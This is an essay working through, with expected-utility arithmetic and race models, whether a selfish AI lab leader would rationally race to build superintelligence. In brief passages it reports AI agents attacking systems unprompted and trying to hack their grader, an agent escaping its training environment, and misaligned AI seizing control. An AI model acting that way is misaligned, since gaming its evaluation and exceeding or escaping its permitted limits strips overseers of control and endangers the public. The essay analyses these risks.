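# Would a Self-Interested AI Lab Leader Rationally Race to Build Superintelligence?

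## The question and the concepts it needs

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are developing increasingly capable artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a conditional ban, notes that many leading AI companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms all humans at essentially every mental task within the coming decade. Some of the people who run these companies also warn that the technology could go catastrophically wrong. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, acknowledged in an interview that AI might escape human control. Umoh observed in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026) that these leaders are still trying to win the race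 they fear.

A lab leader is the person with the most say over whether, and how fast, a leading AI company builds more capable systems. Care for humanity would be an obvious reason for that person to hold back, and selfishness seems an equally good one. A factory owner who poisons a river can live upstream, but a lab leader can't escape human extinction. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "If everyone dies, they die too." Why, then, might building superintelligence still be in a lab leader's interest?

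A leader who could be killed by superintelligence might still build it, partly because the outcome is uncertain whether they build or hold back. Building might go well, and the owner of an obedient superintelligence might become richer and more powerful than anyone in history. Holding back gives little protection if a rival builds the same thing next year. A philosophy teacher reports in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* that students who grasp the danger ask why anyone is still building, and that the usual reply is that developers are in an arms race and others will build it if they don't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found American AI developers converging on a similar view, that progress may soon need to slow and that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

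Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against racing to AGI* that people who think racing serves the major players' own interests underrate the risks, overrate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives. They focus especially on powerful nations. The balance of risks and benefits may be different for a lab leader, who could lose their own life and stands to gain from a company.

### Superintelligence, alignment and catastrophe

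Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it in much the same way. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard, met by AI that matches or beats humans across a wide range of mental work. Economists who model the race often write about AGI, but their arguments also apply to superintelligence because they need only two features that both share: a huge prize for whoever gets there first and some chance of disaster.

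An AI is aligned if it does what its controllers intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes alignment more broadly, as behaviour in line with human values as well as human intentions. The difference matters for a selfish leader because an AI that carried out the leader's wishes perfectly would be aligned in the narrow sense even if those wishes were terrible for everybody else.

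*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as an example of small-scale misalignment. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading their performance. The damage was slight, but Amodei worries about a more capable swarm behaving the same way.

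Catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, caused by misaligned AI, in which the leader also dies or loses everything. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) defines existential risk more broadly, as extinction or any unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. For example, a tyrant with an obedient superintelligence might permanently ruin humanity's prospects, which would be an existential disaster for nearly everyone except the tyrant. Polborn also uses the disaster in his model to represent milder outcomes, such as AI replacing most jobs very quickly. A billionaire could probably avoid being harmed by that, so it gives a selfish leader little reason for restraint.

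### Why speed costs safety

A lab has a limited number of researchers, limited computing power and, if rivals are close, limited time. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays arrival. For example, a lab can't use the same chip to test its current model for deception and train the next one at the same time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives the shortage and slowness of human alignment researchers as a core reason for handing that research to AIs, and adds that the amount of time the AIs have would still matter.

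Safety can also make the product weaker. In Polborn's 2025 model, the developer decides how much the AI may do independently. Tight limits cost nothing to impose and make disaster less likely, but they leave the developer with a less effective technology to compete with.

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which the company was training it. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

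It is harder to say how much a delay would improve safety. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from models that weak. He now thinks an extra year or two, if researchers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks safety and success conflict only partly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies then took much more interest in the practice. If safety attracts staff and customers, some safety work recovers its cost. Amodei still calls the commercial pressure against safety "very real".

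A race here means several developers each trying to reach superintelligence first, when moving faster reduces safety. How hard they race depends partly on the value of finishing second, which may be very little if the winner gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival.

### Three kinds of leader

Self-interest covers the leader's own survival, wealth, status and power. Money alone would be a weak motive for someone who already has more than they can spend. Status and power would be stronger motives, because only one person can be first.

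A purely selfish leader cares only about their own welfare. They give great weight to their own death and none to the deaths of eight billion strangers. A mainly selfish leader also cares about family, and to some extent about humanity, but would accept a small risk to humanity for a large enough personal gain. Having children gives this leader a reason not to race, because the children would die in a catastrophe, and a reason to race, because they would share in the gains. An altruistic leader gives everyone's welfare roughly equal weight.

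An altruistic leader might also choose to build superintelligence. Amodei writes that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without that company. He may be wrong, but an altruist who believed this would build, and from the outside would look much like a selfish leader.

### Expected utility and the four payoffs

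Expected utility is the standard way to compare gambles. The person deciding gives every possible outcome a payoff, a number for how good it is for them. For each option, they multiply each payoff by the outcome's probability and add up the results. They then choose the option with the highest total.

A builder can work on the ground or, for better pay, on a roof. Suppose the ground job is worth 100 to her, the roof job 101 if she survives, and death 0. If the roof job carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal fall, its expected utility is 0.999 × 101, or about 100.9, and she should take it. If the chance is 1 in 50, its expected utility drops to about 99, and she should stay on the ground. Her break-even risk, at which the two jobs have equal expected utility, is 1 in 101.

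People do take such jobs, and Polborn uses them to explain what economists mean when they value a life at, say, $10 million. They mean that people accept somewhat more danger for somewhat higher wages, especially when the probabilities are low, not that many people would agree to certain death for $10 million. A lab leader may be facing a risk hundreds of times larger than a roofer's, so everyday behaviour is an unreliable guide to what that leader would accept.

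The leader's gamble has four payoffs.

| Payoff | Outcome | What it holds for a purely selfish leader |
|---|---|---|
| S | Today's situation continues | Present wealth and standing, an ordinary lifespan |
| W | The leader wins the race safely | Whatever an obedient superintelligence can provide, plus power over others |
| L | Someone else wins safely | Survival, on terms that the winner may set |
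| D | Catastrophe | Death, or the loss of everything |

A leader with no rivals compares S with a mixture of W and D. If there are rivals, S may not be available for long, so the leader compares different mixtures of W, L and D instead.

People can rank these outcomes in the same order and still disagree enormously about how far apart they are. Polborn's example is Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. When Compton heard that a bomb might set off the oceans or the atmosphere, his first reaction was that slavery under the Nazis would be better than any chance of ending mankind. In the terms above, he put W no higher than L, so that no prize could justify extra risk. Later he settled on a threshold of about three in a million. If the bomb would have turned certain defeat into certain victory, that threshold implies that the loss from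 defeat to the end of mankind was roughly 300,000 times as large as the gain from defeat to victory. The physicists' calculation came out just under the threshold, but Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" and suggests that 1 per cent might have been more realistic. A purely selfish man in Compton's position could have tolerated far more risk, because he would have counted only his own life in D, not all of mankind.

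The probability of catastrophe also varies with what developers do. Amodei rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice", arguing that the risk depends on how developers train their systems, how well they can inspect them, and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. A leader therefore chooses whether to build, how fast, and how carefully, and each combination has its own probability of catastrophe.

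### Who bears the cost of extinction

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that most of the harm from extinction would fall on people other than the one deciding whether to risk it. Someone who can risk humanity for private gain will therefore accept more risk than is best for society, even if they sincerely want humanity to survive.

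One of her examples is a developer who must either deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project. The developer believes that models become an existential threat at some unknown scale, and that there is a 1 per cent chance this model has reached it. The developer values humanity's future more than a career, but not ten times more, and calling off the project would badly damage the career. Suppose the career is worth 1 and humanity's future 10. Deploying has an expected loss of 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, while cancelling loses 1 if it ends the career, so the developer deploys. Cancelling would be the better choice only if humanity's future were worth more than 100 careers, or if the risk rose above 10 per cent.

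The developer in Grace's example is mainly selfish, but the example leaves out the developer's own death. That fits her argument, which she applies to cases where the danger is uncertain or distant enough not to cancel the other benefits. In 2022 she could cite a large class of scenarios in which the disaster would take decades to arrive. That support has weakened, because a leader who believes Amodei's September 2026 warning has to expect to be alive for the catastrophe. Amodei wrote that a misaligned swarm might be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and that the possible damage would grow from there if AI became more powerful without safeguards.

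Ordinary pollution is a poor comparison for the same reason. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the textbook case, in which a third party suffers all the harm, with a race in which disaster strikes every player alike. Extinction would kill a selfish leader too, which is about as great a harm as one person can suffer, but that leader's death would be only one among eight billion. Self-interest therefore gives the leader some reason for restraint, but far less than concern for everyone would.

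Grace's second argument is that if other people will take the same dangerous step anyway, the real downside of taking it oneself is smaller. Suppose rivals alone create a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and one more lab would raise it to 22 per cent. The head of that lab may believe the full 22 per cent and still count only the added risk, 2 percentage points, against the decision.

Two standard games model what can happen next. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building whether or not the other does, though both would be better off if neither built than if both did. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to build if the other builds. Trust can be enough to keep both sides from building in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would build even if certain that the other would not.

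### Rational for the leader, good for humanity, and what leaders do

A choice is rational for the leader if it has the highest expected utility given the leader's own payoffs and beliefs. This standard is undemanding, since someone who craved power and had convinced himself that the risk was only 1 per cent could meet it while being badly wrong about the risk. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI chief executives are, if anything, understating the danger. Dung's objection is strongest against the numbers that go into the calculation.

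A choice that is rational for each leader can be bad for humanity and for the leaders themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the number of competitors passes a critical level, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it is in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

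Actual leaders may be doing something else. If Anyone Builds It says the game-theoretic story has some truth to it but that people overstate it. Its own explanation relies more on the field having grown used to extreme risks, and on executives repeating the arguments about extinction without quite believing them.

Theory can establish which payoffs and probabilities would make racing rational, but not whether they describe any real leader. Experiments can test whether people race when the theory predicts it, but losing a small sum is a poor stand-in for dying. Surveys record the risks that people say they would accept. The leaders' own record is the only direct evidence about them, and it is hard to interpret. A chief executive who calls for regulation may be worried about the public. Bueno de Mesquita points out that such an executive may also want common rules because they would relieve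 the pressure on the company to sacrifice safety to keep up with its rivals.

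## A lab leader's gamble worked out in numbers

This calculation treats the leader as one person making one decision and assumes that rivals don't respond to it. Modelling their responses would require game theory. Under these assumptions, whether racing is rational depends on the four payoffs and a few probabilities. The payoffs below are illustrative, as are any probabilities without a named source.

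### If nobody else can build it

A leader without rivals who holds back keeps today's situation, worth S. A leader who builds faces a probability p of catastrophe, worth D, and otherwise wins safely, worth W. The expected utility of building is

(1 − p) × W + p × D

Building pays when that total is greater than S. Collecting the terms in p gives W − p × (W − D) > S, and solving for p gives

p < (W − S) / (W − D)

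The right-hand side is the break-even risk. Its numerator is the gain from a safe win, and its denominator is the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes.

Payoffs have no natural zero or unit, so for a purely selfish leader we can set D to 0 and S to 1, which leaves only W to choose.

| Leader | W | S | D | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, small prize | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 9% |
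| Selfish, larger prize | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Selfish, huge prize | 10 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Huge prize, also cares about others | 10 | 1 | −9 | 47% |

The leader in the last row loses 10 in a catastrophe instead of 1, because other people's deaths count for nine times as much as their own. That roughly halves the risk they will accept. A real person who cares this much about others might also put a higher value on W, since other people would share in a good outcome, which would raise the break-even risk again.

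A W of 10 is extreme, even for someone who might own an obedient superintelligence. Payoffs represent the gambles a person would take, not sums of money, so a leader with a W of 2 would stake their life on a coin toss for the prize, and one with a W of 10 would accept a nine in ten chance of dying. Probably few billionaires would take that second gamble to multiply their fortune by ten.

The formula gives the minimum value a leader who decides to build must place on a safe win, though not how much the leader actually values it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 per cent, 20 per cent and sometimes far higher. A selfish leader with no rivals who believes the odds are 10 per cent and still builds must value a safe win at 1.11 or more. The minimum rises to 1.25 at 20 per cent and 2 at 50 per cent.

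In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described his "Faust parameter", the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 0.02, which corresponds to a W of about 1.02 on the scale above. Some readers mistook this limit for his estimate of the danger, a separate number that a decision also requires. When pressed, he also gave about 2 per cent as the chance that the AI race would play a central causal role in human extinction. His limit concerns a danger to everybody, so a purely selfish person with the same curiosity might accept more.

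#### One gamble or many

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model separately. If a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's releases too. After 35 such releases, the chance of a catastrophe is about 51 per cent. The leader should therefore compare the break-even risk with the risk of the whole programme.

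Even a leader who does this can have reason to finish a programme they should not have started. Suppose the break-even risk is 40 per cent, the programme needs 35 releases, and the prize comes only at the end. At the start, the total risk is above 40 per cent, so the leader should refuse. But suppose they underestimated the danger, began, and survived the first 20 releases. The remaining 15 carry a risk of 26 per cent, which is below the break-even level. A leader who now sees the danger correctly should therefore finish, because expected utility depends only on future outcomes.

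#### Holding back is not free of risk, and neither choice is final

The formula treats S as certain, but something else could kill a leader who holds back. Häggström reports that Aaronson defends his 2 per cent partly by arguing that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and that AI might save us from them. Suppose those other dangers carry a 10 per cent chance of death that a safe superintelligence would remove. Holding back is then worth 0.9 instead of 1. The break-even risk doubles from 9 to 18 per cent for the leader with a W of 1.1, but rises only from 90 to 91 per cent for the leader with a W of 10. Ageing is the most important danger of this kind, and life-expectancy estimates of W start from it.

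A leader with no rivals can also wait. Suppose W is 1.5, which makes the break-even risk 33 per cent, and the leader thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 39 per cent. The average risk is 20 per cent, so building now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, compared with 1 for never building. But if a year of research would reveal the true risk, the leader could wait, then build if it is 1 per cent and stop if it is 39 per cent. That plan has an expected utility of about 1.24. Unless the delay itself reduces expected utility by more than the difference of about 0.04, even a selfish leader who would accept today's risk should wait.

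### If rivals will build anyway

Rivals who are certain to build take S away. The leader now chooses between joining the race and watching it, and needs three probabilities:

- r, the chance of catastrophe if the leader stays out
- a, the added risk if the leader joins
- q, the leader's own chance of a safe win

A leader who stays out gets D with probability r and otherwise lives in a world where someone else has won, worth L:

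r × D + (1 − r) × L

A leader who joins wins with probability q, dies with probability r + a, and gets L in the remaining cases:

q × W + (r + a) × D + (1 − q − r − a) × L

Subtracting the total for staying out from the total for joining leaves q × (W − L) − a × (L − D). Building therefore pays when

q × (W − L) > a × (L − D)

The left side is the chance of winning multiplied by how much better it is to win than to let someone else win. The right side is the added risk multiplied by what the leader loses if a catastrophe replaces someone else's safe win.

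Suppose the leader has a 25 per cent chance of a safe win and would add 5 percentage points to the risk, with L at 1 and D at 0. If W is 3, the left side is 0.25 × (3 − 1), or 0.5, which is ten times the right side of 0.05, so the leader should build. If W is 1.1, the left side falls to 0.025, which is less than 0.05, so the leader should stay out. The two sides are equal when W is 1.2.

The decision doesn't depend on r, the risk that rivals create. Whether r is 1 per cent or 40 per cent, the leader's choice is the same as long as q and a stay the same. This is how firms can rationally race when the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found. Suppose a leader has a W of 1.3, and the risk is 40 per cent if they stay out and 45 per cent if they join. With no rivals, their break-even risk would be 23 per cent, so they would refuse a 45 per cent gamble.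 With rivals, joining is worth 0.625 and staying out is worth 0.6, so they join. Both values are far below the 1 they would have if nobody built superintelligence.

A very dangerous race limits q, the chance of winning and surviving. If rivals alone bring a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, q can't be more than 10 per cent. The added risk, a, may shrink too, because the leader adds risk only in cases where rivals wouldn't have caused a catastrophe anyway. If each lab's danger is independent of the others', q and a shrink in the same proportion and the decision stays the same.

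#### How large is the added risk?

Nobody has measured how much one lab could reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down, but an economic model gives a rough idea. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) simulates three labs racing through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if all three labs race at full speed. If one lab almost stops its capability research, its two rivals slow down somewhat and the chance falls to 57 per cent. If a common rule holds all three to that same slow pace, it falls to 6 per cent.

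One lab's added risk in this model is therefore 18 points, much more than the 5 in the example. Its chance of a safe win, q, is also smaller, at about 8 per cent, because the labs survive a quarter of the time and each wins a third of those times. With L at 1 and D at 0, and ignoring the slim chance that the slow lab wins anyway, racing is worthwhile only if W is above about 3.2. Gan sets the winner's prize at three times what every surviving lab keeps, which makes W equal to 4, so racing is still worthwhile, with an expected gain of 0.25 against an expected loss of 0.18. The 75 per cent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents the results as illustrations. Still, the model suggests that the 5-point example is favourable to the case for building, because a race dangerous enough to worry about may have both a higher added risk and a lower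 chance of a safe win.

A leader may also believe that their lab makes the whole race safer, as Amodei and his co-founders did when they started Anthropic. The added risk, and so the right side of the formula, is then negative, which makes building the better choice for anyone who prefers winning to losing, even slightly. This belief is very convenient for someone who already wants to build, so a selfish leader who values their life should check it more carefully than any other input.

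#### When rivals are a reason to stay out

The fact that other labs are racing doesn't prove that racing is in anyone's interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares the labs to cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies drag in theirs. Each horse might hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and seeing the neighbours pull theirs in is no evidence about which.

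The presence of rivals can also make a leader decide against building superintelligence. Suppose W is 3 and L is 2.9, because whoever wins will share nearly everything worth having. With no rivals, this leader would accept a 67 per cent risk to get from 1 to 3. With rivals, the same 25 per cent chance of winning adds only 0.025 to the expected value, while the same 5 points of added risk lower it by 0.145, so the leader should let somebody else build it.

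Matthew Barnett comes close to describing this world in a May 2025 discussion of the essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. He argues that the main benefits of advanced AI, higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would spread far beyond the first lab to succeed. He thinks labs move fast because they disagree with their critics about the size of the risks and benefits, not because competition has trapped them. If he is right about the benefits, a leader who mainly wants health and comfort gains little from winning. Such a leader might still join the race if their own work would bring the cures forward by several years, a possibility the formula leaves out. A leader who wants to be in charge would set L much lower.

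How bad D is compared with L matters just as much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states instead of two companies. It sets the value of a safe win at 1 and lets the cost of catastrophe exceed that, because otherwise the model could never treat extinction as worse than domination by a rival. When racing carries a 15 per cent risk, there are thresholds of cost above which a state does best to pause even if the other side keeps going. The lab leader has a similar threshold. With a 25 per cent chance of winning and 5 points of added risk, staying out is better if the gap between losing and dying is more than five times the gap between winning and losing.

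### An open letter to the heads of AI labs

*Letter to Heads of AI labs*, an open letter from October 2025, tries this exercise on the leaders themselves. It addresses Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others by name and asks them to shut their labs voluntarily. It appeals to their own interests, including any wish to become immortal or rule the world.

The author puts the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at 25 per cent. If it arrives, the author gives a 30 per cent chance of extinction, 40 per cent that the winner becomes permanent world dictator, and 30 per cent that something nobody has foreseen happens. The leader reading the letter has a one-in-three chance of being the winner. Multiplying these figures gives the probability of each outcome.

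| Outcome by 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 7.5% |
| The leader becomes permanent world dictator | 3.3% |
| Someone else becomes permanent world dictator | 6.7% |
| Superintelligence, with some unforeseen result | 7.5% |
| No superintelligence, and the race continues | 50% |
| No superintelligence, and AI progress hits a wall | 25% |

The author adds that the leader would become a trillionaire in half the cases where the race continues and would be worth at least $100 billion in most cases where progress stalls.

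The argument rests on extinction (7.5 per cent) and somebody else's dictatorship (6.7 per cent) each being more likely than the leader's own dictatorship (3.3 per cent). The author would turn down the gamble, but calls the numbers "non-robust guesswork" and urges lab leaders to use their own.

#### What the comparison leaves out

Both comparisons use probabilities without payoffs. A 7.5 per cent chance of losing something can be well worth taking for a 3.3 per cent chance of gaining something much bigger. Counting only extinction and the leader's own dictatorship, and measuring both from today's situation, the leader should refuse if

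3.3 × (W − S) < 7.5 × (S − D)

So the letter's conclusion holds only if the gain from ruling the world is less than about 2.25 times the loss from extinction, which means a W below about 3.25 when S is 1 and D is 0. Many people would put W well below that, and some wouldn't want to rule the world at all. But the letter is meant to persuade people who might want to, and a leader with a W of 10 would find the gamble excellent.

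The other outcomes could make the gamble better or worse. If living under somebody else's permanent dictatorship were as bad as death, the gain would have to be 4.25 times the loss for the gamble to be worth taking. On the other side, the letter gives the leader a 40 per cent chance of becoming enormously richer without superintelligence arriving. If that wealth were worth a tenth as much as staying alive, it would offset more than half of the expected loss from extinction. But the letter makes the fair point that a trillionaire in a continuing race will face the same risk again within five years. Five rounds at 7.5 per cent each give a 32 per cent chance of extinction.

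#### Would quitting make the leader any safer?

A commenter on the letter found a bigger gap in its argument. If a leader quits, their chance of becoming dictator drops from 3.3 per cent to zero, but it is unclear why the chance of extinction would also drop. The commenter suggested arguing instead that alignment is hard, and that aligning a superintelligence to one person's dictatorship is much harder still.

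In reply, the author said a lab head could do a lot to prevent extinction by not running a lab. They could work full time to convince everyone they know that extinction is coming, then try to convince the public, and run for office in the United States to get a pause. The author conceded that the letter had no detailed plan for a well-connected billionaire, and said somebody should write one.

The formula with rivals shows how much depends on that reply. Suppose, generously, that life under somebody else's rule is no worse than life today, so L is 1. A leader with a W of 1.1 should quit if doing so lowers the chance of extinction by more than a third of a percentage point. With a W of 2, quitting has to remove 3.3 of the 7.5 points, and with a W of 3.25, all 7.5. Comparing extinction directly with dictatorship gave the same limit of 3.25, so that comparison works only if one leader's resignation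 would end the whole danger.

The letter's second comparison has a worse problem. If rivals keep racing, a leader who quits makes somebody else's dictatorship more likely, so a leader who fears living under a rival has a reason to stay in the race.

Experts cited by Fortune (2026) doubt that one company can credibly slow down alone. Carl Shulman makes a similar argument about countries in the discussion of *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. He argues that if the United States slowed down without a durable agreement, its lead would shrink, it would have less room to pause at the most important moment, and the danger would rise. A commenter, Larks, replied that the country still racing might gain a large enough lead to be careful, might feel less hurried and pause too, or might slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman thought the first two less likely and saw some truth in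 the third, but still expected the gap to close.

Gan's model falls between these positions, since one lab's restraint helps but achieves only 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would. None of this covers the author's proposal, in which the leader quits and then campaigns. A famous founder who resigned and said that the technology would kill everyone might influence governments more than one lab's absence would affect the race. In that case, the relevant number is the difference in danger between the leader building and the leader campaigning, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

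### Which number changes the answer most easily

The leader in the earlier example, with a 25 per cent chance of a safe win, 5 percentage points of added risk, and payoffs of 3, 1 and 0 for W, L and D, should build. The table changes one input at a time and shows the point at which staying out becomes the better choice. All the values are illustrative.

| Input | Starting value | Flips at | What could move it that far |
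|---|---|---|---|
| L, someone else wins | 1 | 2.5 | The winner shares most of the benefits |
| W, the leader wins | 3 | 1.2 | The leader has little use for more power or wealth |
| D, catastrophe | 0 | −9 | The leader also cares about other people |
| q, chance of a safe win | 25% | 2.5% | The lab is far behind, or hardly anyone survives the race |
| a, added risk | 5 points | 50 points | The leader's own lab causes most of the danger |
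| r, risk from rivals alone | Any | Never | Nothing, if the other inputs stay the same |

L needs the smallest change to flip the answer, because a better life under somebody else's victory makes winning less valuable and dying a greater loss. W needs a larger change, but it is also the hardest to estimate. Aaronson's limit corresponds to a W of 1.02, while someone who badly wants power might honestly say 10. The answer therefore depends largely on how much such a person values power.

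Added risk looks almost irrelevant in the table mostly because W starts at 3. Even Gan's 18 points fall well short of the 50 needed to change the answer. For a leader with a W of 1.3, an increase from 5 points to just over 7.5 would change it. The total danger, which gets most of the public attention, never changes the answer by itself.

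## The survival motive: living longer if superintelligence goes well

A leader who never builds superintelligence will still die, probably within a few decades. If an obedient superintelligence could cure ageing, W might be many times S. Someone who cared only about staying alive might then accept a very high risk of catastrophe for the chance of a cure.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how high a risk would be worth taking. He thinks building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk of dying every day, and those risks add up. Surgery carries a large immediate risk but gives the patient many healthy years if it succeeds. Bostrom responds to the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence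 by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

He does the calculation only for people now alive. Because he gives each of them the same average prospects, the result also holds for one selfish person with those prospects.

### From 40 years to 1,400

Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that death rate for ever would live about 1,400 years on average.

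If launching superintelligence carries a risk x of killing everyone immediately, the expected remaining lifespan is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This exceeds 40 years if x is below about 97 per cent. The break-even formula for a leader without rivals gives the same threshold when S is 1, W is 35 and D is 0.

Bostrom's general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Launching raises a person's quality-adjusted life expectancy if

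x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

- m0 is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, here 1 in 40
- m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, here 1 in 1,400
- q0 is the quality of a year of life before the launch
- q1 is the quality of a year of life after it

A constant yearly death rate of m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so m1/m0 is the old life expectancy divided by the new one.

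| Life expectancy after success | Quality of life after success | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | Same as now | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years | Twice as good | 98.6% |
| 1,400 years | Ten times as good | 99.7% |
| 60 years | Same as now | 33.3% |
| 60 years | Twice as good | 66.7% |
| 60 years | Ten times as good | 93.3% |

In the last three rows, success adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to stop. The break-even risk then falls to a third unless life also gets much better. A lab leader's life probably has less room to improve than most people's. Bostrom points out that people who are comfortable and secure should want superintelligence later than people who are old, sick, poor or miserable, because they have more to lose and waiting does them less harm.

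### Giving less weight to distant years

The 97 per cent figure counts a year of life in the fourteenth century from now as equal to next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate, a percentage by which the value of a year shrinks for each year of delay. With a constant death rate, the value of a life measured in today's years is

1 / (death rate + discount rate)

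At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the ordinary life is worth 1 / (0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years, and the 1,400-year life is worth 1 / (0.0007 + 0.03), or about 33. The longer life is now worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, so the break-even risk drops to about 44 per cent. It is 61 per cent at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent and 32 per cent at a rate of 5 per cent.

Discounting also makes the exact length of life after superintelligence almost irrelevant. At 3 per cent, even an endless life would be worth only 33.3 years, which raises the break-even risk from 44 to 45 per cent. This partly answers a reader who complained, in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that 1,400 years was an arbitrary figure and a million would have served as well. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, and said that his fuller models wouldn't always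 favour an immediate launch even for a billion years of life. Quality of life matters more in those models because improvements start straight away. If life after superintelligence is twice as good, the break-even risk at 3 per cent rises back to 72 per cent.

Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already has plenty. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin for double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death. He models this with a curve from health economics, in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. Doubling a lifespan multiplies its value by only 1.67, and 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40. This lowers the break-even risk without discounting from 97 to 93 per cent.

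Even someone with that curve is bold, since they would accept a 40 per cent chance of dying now to double their remaining years. The curve is estimated from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it keeps its shape over centuries. Someone who thought 1,400 years only three times as good as 40 would have a break-even risk of 67 per cent. So the survival motive can justify a large gamble under many plausible preferences, but 97 per cent is close to the most it could justify.

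### How long to wait for better safety

The comparison so far is between launching now and never launching. A selfish person might do better to launch later, once researchers have made the system safer, but they may die before then.

Bostrom calculates the best delay for different starting risks and different rates of safety progress. A rate of 10 per cent means the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The results selected here assume that life after the launch is longer but no better than before.

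| Discount rate | Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| None | 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| None | 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 3% | 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
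| 3% | 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% | 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Very fast progress makes the best delay short because the danger is soon gone. Very slow progress can also make it short, because the person would probably die before waiting did much good. Long delays are best at rates between these extremes, and mostly when the starting risk is high. A delay of 75.8 years is close to never launching, since a person with the death rate Bostrom assumes has only a 15 per cent chance of living that long.

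Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research when a system capable of becoming superintelligent first exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, such a system is available immediately, and the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, at 25 per cent for the next year, and much more slowly after that. With a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years before full deployment, which cuts the risk by nearly half. At 5 per cent the best pause is under four months, and at 80 per cent it is over six years. Bostrom summarises his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then be prepared to slow down before deploying it fully.

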